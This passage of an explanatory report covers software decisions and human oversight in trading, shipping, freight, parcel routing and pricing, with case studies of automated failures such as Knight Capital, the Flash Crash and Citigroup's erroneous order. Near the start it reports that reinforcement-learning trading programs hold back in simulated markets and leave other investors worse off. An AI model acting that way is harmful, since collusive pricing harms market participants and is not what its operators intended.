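The programs still held back in such markets, but they did so because they had learned badly, a mechanism Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If random traders happen to buy when a program places a large buy order, the price jumps and the order does poorly. The program then lowers its estimate of large orders and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the random traders sell instead, the order does unusually well, the program tries it again, and ordinary results soon correct the estimate. Underestimates of large orders therefore last longer than overestimates.

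Other investors could lose out in both cases. In the two-trader example, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the share's true value when the traders compete, but only halfway when they hold back. Someone who sells at £100.45 instead of £100.60 gets 15p less per share.

### How convincing is the trading result?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that there can be no collusion without an agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, and the seller who gets 15p less loses the same amount whether or not anyone intended it. Brown's objection is stronger for the programs that learned badly, because they are not responding to one another.

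The lack of evidence from real markets is a bigger problem. The paper reports a simulation, and its July 2025 version was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, although the *American Economic Review* had invited a revised version, according to co-author Winston Wei Dou's web page (2023). In conference slides with the same title, Yang (2025) describes the question as how the programs behave once learning has stabilised, but real markets may change before that happens.

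Slow learning is less of an obstacle here than in fuel retail. Calvano and colleagues' pricing systems took 850,000 rounds to learn, which a program trading once a second on the London Stock Exchange would complete in about 28 trading days. The number of rounds might differ in another market, but a month of trading is at least a realistic training period.

More competition could also undo the effect. If a third trader learns that the share is worth £100.90 while the other two are holding back, its best choice is to buy 2,250 shares as well. The price then rises to £100.675, higher than when only two traders competed. Whether this happens depends on how many firms have the same information, and firms try to keep valuable information secret.

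The limits in Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 would not catch trading programs that hold back, because their orders are smaller than usual and their prices are unremarkable. A supervisor could instead adapt the test that forces a price cut in pricing software, making one program place a large order and checking whether the others then trade more aggressively. That test could reveal programs that punish each other but would miss those that hold back because they learned badly. To find those, the supervisor would have to check whether a program could have earned more by placing larger orders.

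## What do shipping and delivery firms leave to software?

Shipping and delivery firms leave most of the calculation to software, but they differ in how freely a person can reject the result. A ship's captain can turn down a suggested speed or route, while a parcel driver is usually expected to follow the software's order of stops.

| Decision | What the software chooses | Usual pace | Who can refuse |
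|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's speed and route | Course and engine speed | Hours or days | The master |
| Freight price | A quote for a container or a truckload | Seconds to days | Pricing staff, if the firm sends them the quote first |
| Port and warehouse schedule | Which ship, crane or shelf comes next | Seconds to days | The planner |
| Delivery route | The order of stops | Minutes | The planner, and sometimes the driver |

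### How fast should a ship sail?

A ship's daily fuel use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so slowing down a little saves a lot of fuel. Suppose a ship burns 100 tonnes of fuel a day at 20 knots (nautical miles an hour). At that speed, a voyage of 9,600 nautical miles takes 20 days and uses 2,000 tonnes. At 16 knots the ship burns 100 × (16/20)³ = 51.2 tonnes a day, so the voyage takes 25 days and uses 1,280 tonnes. If fuel costs $600 a tonne, the slower voyage saves $432,000.

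The five extra days cost money too, because the firm has to pay for the ship and its crew and can't use them for another cargo. If a day of the ship's time costs C dollars and its speed is v knots, the voyage costs

400C/v + 3,000v² dollars.

The first term is the ship's time and the second is fuel. The total is lowest when v³ = C/15.

| Cost of the ship's time | Total at 20 knots | Total at 16 knots | Cheapest speed |
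|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 a day | $2,000,000 | $1,768,000 | 13.9 knots |
| $100,000 a day | $3,200,000 | $3,268,000 | 18.8 knots |

Slowing to 16 knots saves $232,000 on the cheaper ship and loses $68,000 on the more expensive one. The software can calculate this instantly, but someone has to enter the value of a day of the ship's time, which changes with the freight market. The software also needs the fuel price, because doubling it to $1,200 a tonne would lower the cheapest speed by about a fifth.

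Sailing 10% below a ship's rated speed can cut fuel consumption by 25%, according to Global Maritime Forum's *Enablers and challenges to operational efficiency pilots*. That is close to the 27% daily saving expected if fuel use per day varies with the cube of speed. Over a whole voyage, the expected saving is only 19%, because the slower ship spends longer at sea.

Even when slower sailing would be profitable, firms may not do it. A customer who hires a ship by the day often pays for the fuel, while the owner and crew gain little from saving it. The Global Maritime Forum reports that the industry has struggled to get beyond isolated trials because shipowners, their customers and port terminals would all have to take part.

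### Planning around the weather

Voyage-planning software combines a forecast of wind, waves and currents with a model of how much fuel the ship burns in those conditions, then searches for the best combination of route and speed. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026) explains that some fuel models are based on physics and others on the ship's past records. The review describes one system that minimises fuel while keeping to an arrival time, a maximum speed and the engine's safe power limit. Another weighs passage time, fuel and safety against one another, so someone has to decide how much extra fuel a safer passage is worth.

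In calm water, a ship that must arrive at a fixed time uses the least fuel by holding a steady speed. The ship in the example burns 51.2 tonnes a day at a steady 16 knots, but would average 53.6 if it spent half its time at 18 knots and half at 14. In bad weather, each knot takes more fuel against a headwind, so the ship saves fuel by slowing down there and catching up later.

In *How much can energy-efficient voyage planning save*, Kisialiou and Halvorsen-Weare (2026) separately estimated the gains from choosing a ship's speed and from choosing its route. They work at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and used its EcoRouter software to simulate 48 weekly crossings from New Orleans to Rotterdam between October 2023 and August 2024. Each crossing used the same ship and had 18 days. In the comparison voyage, the ship took the shortest path at constant speed.

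Letting the software vary the speed along that path cut energy use by about 7% on average. Letting it also choose the route saved another 6.96%, for a total of 14.22%. The gain from routing was 2–5% in summer but over 20% in two stormy weeks.

These savings are probably higher than a real ship would achieve. The simulation used historical weather, so the software planned with information that a master setting out on an 18-day voyage wouldn't have. The comparison voyage also took the shortest path regardless of weather, but a real master would avoid at least the worst storms.

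The choice of comparison voyage can greatly change the measured savings. *BERS* (2026) reports average energy savings of 23–59% in simulated ocean crossings, also measured against the shortest path. Part of that saving comes from departures in extreme weather, when the shortest path used a lot of energy.

A real voyage can also use more fuel than the shortest path would. ABS, an American organisation that certifies ships, estimated the fuel needed for three versions of one voyage, each lasting 430 hours: 646 tonnes on the shortest path, 726 on the path the ship took and 595 on the best path, which software chose. The software's route therefore saves 8% compared with the shortest path and 18% compared with the path the ship took.

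Suppliers of voyage software have the same difficulty. Syroco, a French supplier, is unusually frank about it in *How we cut a ship's fuel by 12.4% without changing distance*. The 12.4% is an estimate, because the ship never made the voyage used for comparison. DNV, another organisation that certifies ships, verified Syroco's estimation method but not that figure. Syroco's rival Sofar Ocean claims average savings of 4–8%, according to Bunker Market's *Sofar Ocean Releases Wayfinder Savings Report 2025*.

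Measurements from working ships can combine the effects of several technologies. SINTEF reports that the chemical tanker Bow Olympus saves five tonnes of fuel a day, but that figure covers both its sails and its AI weather routing.

In a randomised trial, researchers would give advice to some captains and not to others, then compare how much fuel their ships burned, so they wouldn't have to imagine the other voyage. *Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions in the Shipping Industry*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, describes a plan for a similar one with the ship manager Bernhard Schulte. For nine months, software would give some captains personal feedback on things like how they run their engines. J-PAL calls it the first test of how management practices affect fuel efficiency in shipping, though it would test feedback to captains and not the routes that software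 picks.

### The master's right to refuse

International law protects a master who rejects a route on safety grounds. Under Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, no one may prevent or restrict a decision that is necessary, in the master's professional judgement, for safety of life or protection of the marine environment. This applies to the owner, the customer who has chartered the ship and the operating company, according to the text reproduced by shipinspection.eu. In the UK, *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* set a similar rule for decisions necessary for safe navigation.

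The SOLAS rule applies however good the software's advice is. If a route saves 80 tonnes of fuel but takes the ship close to a storm, the master can refuse it without having to show that the forecast was wrong. The rule doesn't protect a master who ignores a recommended speed in calm weather because he wants to get home sooner. That is a commercial decision, and the company may object to it.

Masters also reject advice because it is poor. Sofar Ocean, which benefits when masters follow advice, gives examples in which the forecast didn't match the sea, the engine speed was unrealistic for the ship, or the advice arrived two days late. A supplier can therefore learn from a master's refusal that its fuel model needs correcting.

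Commercial pressure can weaken the right to refuse in practice. CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, published a complaint that some charter contracts for short-sea ships handed the master's authority to staff on shore. The contracts required ships to berth on their starboard side whatever the wind and tide, and masters who didn't comply could lose their posts. This is one person's account, but the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure shipowners against liability, acknowledges in its guidance that some masters hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions.

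### Can a ship sail without a crew?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will test it before IMO adopts a binding version, which it expects to do by July 2030. That version would come into force in January 2032. IMO says few ships sail with no crew or under remote control so far, but successful trials are increasing.

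IMO began studying how its rules would apply to such ships in 2018, as the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) recounts. For that study it used four degrees of autonomy:

1. Some functions are automated, and seafarers are on board to operate and control the ship.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers on board.
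4. The ship's own system makes decisions and acts on them.

The adopted code, which appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), uses "modes of operation". Each function can be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode can change during a voyage. For example, a ship might navigate autonomously in open water and have a person steer it into port. This approach fits the four-function framework of Parasuraman and colleagues better than a single grade for the whole ship would. The code also divides control into the same four parts, from gathering information to acting on it.

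Every ship under the code must have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode. The master can work from a control centre on shore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time.

An autonomous system may write the voyage plan, but it shouldn't be able to use or change the plan without the master's approval, so a human is in the loop for planning. Once the voyage has begun, the system can follow the approved route and act to avoid collisions by itself, with people supervising "on the loop". It should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the plan. The override must be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

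Under the code, each ship has an "operational envelope", which sets out the conditions it can handle, such as sea areas, traffic and weather. If the ship leaves that envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designers have planned and tested, such as holding position until a person takes over. The system should also log its decisions in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what happened, and the operator should keep the data for at least 30 days.

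Under these rules, a ship would not count as autonomous just because its master uses weather-routing software. The code applies when technology adds to or replaces the crew's work by operating functions autonomously or remotely, and it states that more advanced automation alone is not enough. On most ships, the master still uses the software as a source of advice.

### Quoting a price for freight

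Container lines such as Maersk sell some of their space online at prices that change with demand, and some through contracts that fix a rate for months. As with airline seats, a slot left empty at departure earns nothing.

Suppose a ship has one slot left and a customer offers $1,500 for it. The shipping line estimates a 50% chance that someone will pay $2,500 before departure; otherwise the slot will go unfilled. Waiting is worth $1,250 on average, so the software should accept the $1,500. If the chance rises to 70%, waiting is worth $1,750 and the software should refuse. The software can recalculate this after every booking, while pricing staff set the lowest and highest rates it may offer.

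A freight broker promises a customer a price for moving a truckload and then has to find a trucker who will do it for less. Suppose the broker expects to pay the trucker $1,700. A quote of $2,000 wins the job 30% of the time and earns an average of $90 per request. A quote of $1,900 wins 50% of the time and earns an average of $100, so the software picks the lower quote.

If the trucker actually costs $1,850, the lower quote earns only $25 on average, while the higher one would have earned $45. A broker that underestimates costs also wins more jobs than it should, because customers choose the lower quotes. A manager who looked only at how many jobs the software won might think it was doing well.

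Brokers used to answer such requests by hand, since many arrive as ordinary emails. Large American brokers such as C.H. Robinson now use language-model agents for some of this work. An agent can pick out the places, date and weight from the email, get a rate from a pricing model and reply. Booking agents also arrange the pickup.

A price limit catches only some of the errors an agent could make. If a customer asks for a truck from Boston to Portland, meaning Oregon, and the agent assumes Maine, the price may look normal for a trip of about a hundred miles. Having the agent confirm the full addresses before it quotes would be a better check. As with fuel prices, the broker could also require approval only for unusual cases, such as expensive cargo.

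Outsiders can't easily tell how much these systems earn, because a broker's quotes and its payments to truckers are usually private. German petrol stations, by contrast, have to publish their prices.

### Scheduling ports and warehouses

Port schedules affect how fast ships should sail. If the ship in the earlier example can't get a berth until day 25, arriving on day 20 wastes the 720 tonnes of extra fuel. Slowing down then saves the full $432,000, even if the ship's time costs $100,000 a day. But the port has to tell the ship early enough, and the contract has to let the ship arrive later without losing its place in the queue.

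Software that assigns berths needs a goal, as pricing software does. Suppose two ships arrive together at a terminal with one free berth. The large one needs 24 hours at the berth and loses $5,000 for each hour it waits, while the small one needs six hours and loses $500 per hour. Serving the small ship first keeps the waiting down to six hours but costs $30,000, while serving the large ship first costs only $12,000 but means a 24-hour wait. A planner has plenty of time to compare the two options and overrule the software.

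Once the cargo starts to move, decisions become too frequent for a person to approve each one. A terminal that handles 3,000 containers a day moves one about every 29 seconds, so a planner can't approve where every container goes, but can still decide which ship comes first or close part of the yard.

UPS, the American parcel company, had the same problem when loading its vans. Each loader had to memorise up to three standard routes to place parcels roughly in delivery order. In 2003 the company began introducing software that matches each scanned address to a van and a shelf, then prints a label showing the loader where to put the parcel. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) reports a company estimate that this system and related planning tools were saving 85 million miles of driving a year by 2011.

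UPS was delivering more than 16 million parcels a day from about 1,400 American centres. An average centre loaded around 48 a minute over a four-hour period, so nobody could have approved every label. The centre's planner instead tracked the hours of work building up on each van and moved parcels to another van if a driver had too many hours.

### Why the best delivery route is hard to find

Once a van is full, someone has to decide the order of its stops. Ten stops have 3,628,800 possible orders. With 20 stops, a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check them all. In Fortune's *The shortest distance between two points* (2014), UPS said the number of possible orders on one of its routes had 199 digits, which corresponds to 120 stops.

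Exact methods can find the best order of stops without checking every possibility, because they can rule out large groups at once. But no known method is guaranteed to solve every routing problem quickly, and delivery deadlines make the problem harder. The full vehicle-routing problem also includes deciding which parcels go in which van. UPS kept its existing computer-assisted method for assigning parcels and concentrated on the order of stops.

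In the company's tests, even this smaller problem took too long to solve exactly. UPS didn't know all of a driver's stops until the van was full, and the driver left immediately afterwards. Holland and colleagues report that one idle minute per driver per day would have cost $15 million a year.

UPS therefore built ORION, which looks for a good route quickly without proving that it is the best. One of its basic techniques is to change part of a route and check whether the cost falls. Suppose a van has to visit the four corners of a square with mile-long sides and return to where it started. A route that crosses the square diagonally twice is about 4.8 miles long. Swapping the two middle stops removes both diagonals and shortens the route to 4 miles.

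A search like this can get stuck on a mediocre route that no small change improves. ORION also uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse route to reach a better one later. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* reports that ORION examines more than 200,000 options per route, a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

ORION minimises a cost that includes driving, waiting, late deliveries and departures from a stop's usual place in the route. In a hypothetical case where the designers set the lateness penalty at $2 a minute, the software would schedule a delivery two minutes late to avoid a $6 detour, but would choose the detour to avoid a four-minute delay. A driver who faces a customer annoyed by the delay may not know that the designers chose this penalty.

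### How UPS made the routes usable

The first version of ORION failed its field tests. Its routes were cheaper, but they changed from day to day and did not account for how the loaders had packed the van, so drivers would have wasted time looking for parcels. It scheduled some deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when those businesses expected the driver to collect parcels. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place. UPS halted testing and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

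The team then worked out routes by hand to learn what made a good one. They added limits on how far a stop could move from its usual position, and penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. Local planners could adjust the position limits and add a safety margin before delivery deadlines where traffic was bad. On average, the new routes were better than the ones drivers chose themselves.

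After training its drivers, UPS required them to follow ORION, though Holland and colleagues, who all worked for the company, admit that some drivers could do better than the software. They attribute this partly to faulty data and partly to things a person would notice that the software didn't take into account. The company's planners also used ORION's routes to improve the standard ones and to estimate each driver's workload more accurately, and savings continued to grow in a centre's second year.

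ORION cost about $295 million to develop and introduce. UPS estimated that the system had saved it a total of $320 million by the end of 2015. It expected to save $300–400 million a year, by driving 100 million fewer miles, once all 55,000 American drivers were using ORION. A UPS finance group with no stake in the project verified the estimates, but this was not an outside audit.

UPS's figures are consistent with each other. With 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year, saving 100 million miles a year is about 7.3 miles per driver per day. UPS told Fortune that saving one mile per driver per day was worth up to $50 million a year, which makes 7.3 miles worth up to about $364 million. Because all of these numbers come from UPS, their agreement doesn't show that the software caused the savings.

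UPS compared each centre's performance before and after it introduced ORION, which is more direct evidence than a simulated voyage. But at about the same time, it also corrected maps, updated its estimates of how long tasks take and retrained staff. The team had to stay at a centre until performance had met a set standard for at least two weeks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better data and closer attention from management.

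UPS has since extended ORION. In 2019 it added UPSNav, which gives drivers turn-by-turn directions to places they can't see from the street, such as loading docks, according to Business Review. A later upgrade, dynamic ORION, recalculates routes during the day as traffic, orders and collections change. In 2021 a UPS executive said the upgrade had cut routes by two to four miles per driver, in addition to the eight miles cut by the original system, and that 97% of the vans with ORION were already using it, Supply Chain Dive reports.

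The upgrade also changes when people can check the route. Under the original system, a planner could look at the finished route before the van left, and the driver could study it on a screen at the centre. Dynamic ORION can reorder the remaining stops while the driver is on the road, and the driver may be the first person to see the new route.

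## What goes wrong when decisions outrun supervision?

Most of the best-documented failures began with an ordinary mistake, such as a number entered in the wrong field or a price rule with no maximum, and grew because software kept acting on the mistake until someone stepped in. Many of these cases come from trading, where regulators publish detailed findings. A fuel retailer or shipping line that loses money through a faulty price rarely has to explain what happened.

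### Two price rules that pushed each other up

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Amazon lets outside sellers use algorithms that take account of competitors' prices, as The Register (2011) reported. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept reloading the page until he had worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

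0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

That is growth of about 27% a day, which doubles a price roughly every three days. At one point Eisen saw bordeebook asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds would raise that to about $23.7 million, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

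Each rule made some sense on its own. profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more to make a profit. But neither seller had set a maximum. With a limit of $500, a spiral that started at $134.97 would have ended in the sixth round.

The price rose slowly enough that a seller who checked its prices once a week would have caught it. At one round of price changes a day, the climb from $134.97 to the peak would have taken about seven weeks.

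### The crash of 6 May 2010

Software can also react to trading that it helped cause. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

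In the regulators' account, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. These futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The group's execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

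High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts and then aggressively sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. There were too few other buyers, so the fast traders began rapidly buying from and reselling to each other, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010).

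This trading raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 in this way, an algorithm with a target of 9% of volume will sell 4,500 in the next minute instead of 900. The algorithm uses volume as a measure of how much the market can absorb, but the market may be able to absorb less when volume rises for this reason.

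The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The same fund group had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000, partly by manual trading and partly with algorithms that accounted for price and time as well as volume.

By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied. According to FOW, the sell algorithm continued until 2:51. Meanwhile, the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds. In more than 300 of them, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or $100,000.

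The fund group's order had no price limit. An instruction to stop selling if the price fell by 2%, for example, would have kept the algorithm from selling into the worst of the collapse. It might not have prevented the crash altogether, since traders were already nervous and other firms were selling too.

Economists disagree about how much the fast traders contributed. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the published version, they reported a narrower finding: the fast traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three days before.

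That is a weak defence of the fast traders. On ordinary days they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and this habit could do much more damage when few buyers are left. They were also far too small to absorb the sale. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the fund group wanted to sell 75,000.

The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this research, so the two aren't independent evidence. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund group never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its sell orders were. American prosecutors later accused a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, but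 his plea doesn't settle how much of the fall he caused.

### Forced selling in October 2025

Automatic selling on cryptocurrency exchanges can also create a feedback loop. The exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money, and their software automatically closes a customer's position when the collateral no longer covers the possible loss. A customer who puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $10,000 if the price falls by 10%. The forced sale pushes the price down a little further, which may trigger the next customer's sale.

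On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges closed about $19 billion of leveraged cryptocurrency positions within a day. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued customers' collateral at the prices on its own exchange, so some customers lost positions because of this local drop. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation.

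These figures come from Binance and data companies, so they are less reliable than a regulator's findings. Still, they suggest that a control was missing, namely a limit on how far the collateral price could stray from prices on other exchanges.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the cause was code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

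Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this too, and used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, or on-off switch, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and Knight did not require a second person to check. On that server, the flag now turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

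Before trading began, from about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

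Senior staff were watching and saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started running on those as well.

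That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router within the first second.

Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without checking whether others could send faulty orders. The SEC (2013) announced its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires automatic limits on orders. Knight settled for $12 million, and its trading loss in the larger accident was nearly 40 times that amount.

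### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so he created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader went past several checks without noticing his mistake. He looked at a field that should have shown the order's total value, but a data feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and showed −58,000,000. That looked like the sale he had intended. Other fields on the screen showed the right total, but he didn't check them.

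A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, and one click overrode them all. One soft block was supposed to warn him if a basket exceeded $100 million, but because market data was missing, it only reported that the basket's value was unavailable.

Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second window showed the remaining $196 billion for confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK". Further controls stopped or suspended most of the rest. An execution algorithm was spreading the order over the day, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares fell by more than 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

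Two teams were supposed to catch this kind of mistake. One was on leave and had handed over to another desk, whose staff didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. They were phoning around to find out why the market had fallen. The other team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the error himself and cancelled the order.

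The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had never extended it to London. London did have a hard block of $2 billion on each company's shares, but this was too high to be much use because the mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion per company. London's hard blocks stopped the sale of shares in only 58 of the 349 companies.

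Another limit had become too loose. The execution system suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the accident. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. The two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

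### Zillow's forecasts of house prices

Zillow, an American property website, lost heavily on decisions that took days or weeks. Its Zillow Offers business used software to estimate a home's sale price, made the owner an offer, and repaired and resold the homes it bought. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought about 9,700 homes and sold about 3,000. In November it reduced the value of its unsold homes by about $304 million and announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive said house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

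Zillow's home-buying business had little room for error. If it bought a home for $400,000, spent $12,000 on repairs and selling costs, and resold it for a forecast price of $420,000, it would make $8,000. If the home sold for 5% less than forecast, or $399,000, Zillow would lose $13,000.

A company can lose money on homes even when its price forecasts are right on average, because owners decide which offers to accept. Suppose its software offers $20,000 too much for half the homes and $20,000 too little for the rest. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the company overpays for three-quarters of the homes it buys, and its average overpayment across all purchases is $10,000. The freight broker that underestimates its costs wins too many jobs for the same reason.

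The software may not have been the only cause. Managers had reportedly raised offers to catch up with a faster-growing rival. Zillow could also have limited how many unsold homes it held, and compared recent resale prices with its forecasts before buying more. It stopped making new offers in October, but by then it owned thousands of homes.

### Uber's fares during the Sydney siege

Uber's surge pricing raises fares when passengers outnumber nearby drivers. The higher fare is meant to attract drivers and discourage passengers who can easily wait. On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and many people tried to leave the area at once. Uber's software raised fares to up to four times the usual level, with a minimum fare of about A$100.

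The forecast was fine and the code worked as designed. Demand had risen, but the software had been given a goal that did not depend on the reason. Uber at first defended the fares as a way to bring in drivers. After public criticism, it offered free rides out of the centre and refunded passengers who had already paid.

A simple cap on fares might have led fewer drivers to go towards the siege. Uber avoided this by continuing to pay drivers the higher rate while passengers travelled free. Five months earlier, it had agreed with New York's attorney general to limit surge pricing during emergencies, and it had adopted a similar policy across the United States. Like Citigroup, Uber had a suitable limit in one country but not in another.

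### Which failures could a person have prevented?

Human approval would have helped in some of these cases, but in others the decisions came too fast or a person had already approved the mistake.

| Case | Would approval of each decision have helped? | A limit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon book, 2011 | Yes, at any time over several weeks | A maximum price |
| Crash of May 2010 | Not for individual orders, though someone could have questioned the algorithm's settings | A minimum price or a slower pace of selling |
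| Cryptocurrency, 2025 | No, because there were too many forced sales at once | A maximum gap between the collateral price and other exchanges' prices |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No, because it made about 1,500 trades a second | An automatic stop at a set position |
| Citigroup, 2022 | No, because the trader clicked through both warnings | A maximum value for the whole basket |
| Zillow, 2021 | Perhaps, if reviewers had better information than the software | A maximum number of unsold homes |
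| Uber in Sydney, 2014 | Yes, if the reviewer knew about the siege | A maximum fare increase |

Once Knight's router had started, only an automatic limit could have stopped it in time. But a person could have prevented the accident a few days earlier with a simple double-check of the installation, which the SEC concluded could have revealed the missed server. Even when software makes four million trades, too many for people to approve, a firm can easily have a second technician approve each change to that software.

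A limit would have reduced the number of homes Zillow bought at the wrong price, but it wouldn't have corrected the forecasts. A reviewer might have done better by noticing that recently renovated homes were selling for less than expected, but one who only looked at the software's estimate and approved the offer would have added nothing.

Hard limits also miss smaller mistakes, because a firm has to set them high enough to let its largest genuine orders through. If Citigroup's trader had entered $580 million, ten times what he intended, the order would have passed New York's $4 billion limit, and the firm would still have depended on him to read a warning.

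## Does human review improve the system's decisions?

Human review improves some decisions and makes others worse. In field experiments, people helped most when they knew something that wasn't in the software's data, such as how a new product was likely to sell. They did harm when they overrode good advice out of habit or applied one rule to very different cases. Reviewers rarely face an accident on the scale of Knight Capital's, so the effect of review depends mostly on the thousands of small changes they make.

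### Which overrides raised profits?

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a stock-planning tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products. A merchant might know that a popular car is about to reach the age when its brakes wear out, before the sales records show it. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the records probably contain most of what the merchant knows.

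A later experiment had the opposite average result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants.

These merchants corrected an input, and the software still calculated the stock. That may be a better division of labour, because people can add what they know about demand without redoing the calculation. But the two experiments tested different tools, so the division of labour may not be the only reason their results differed.

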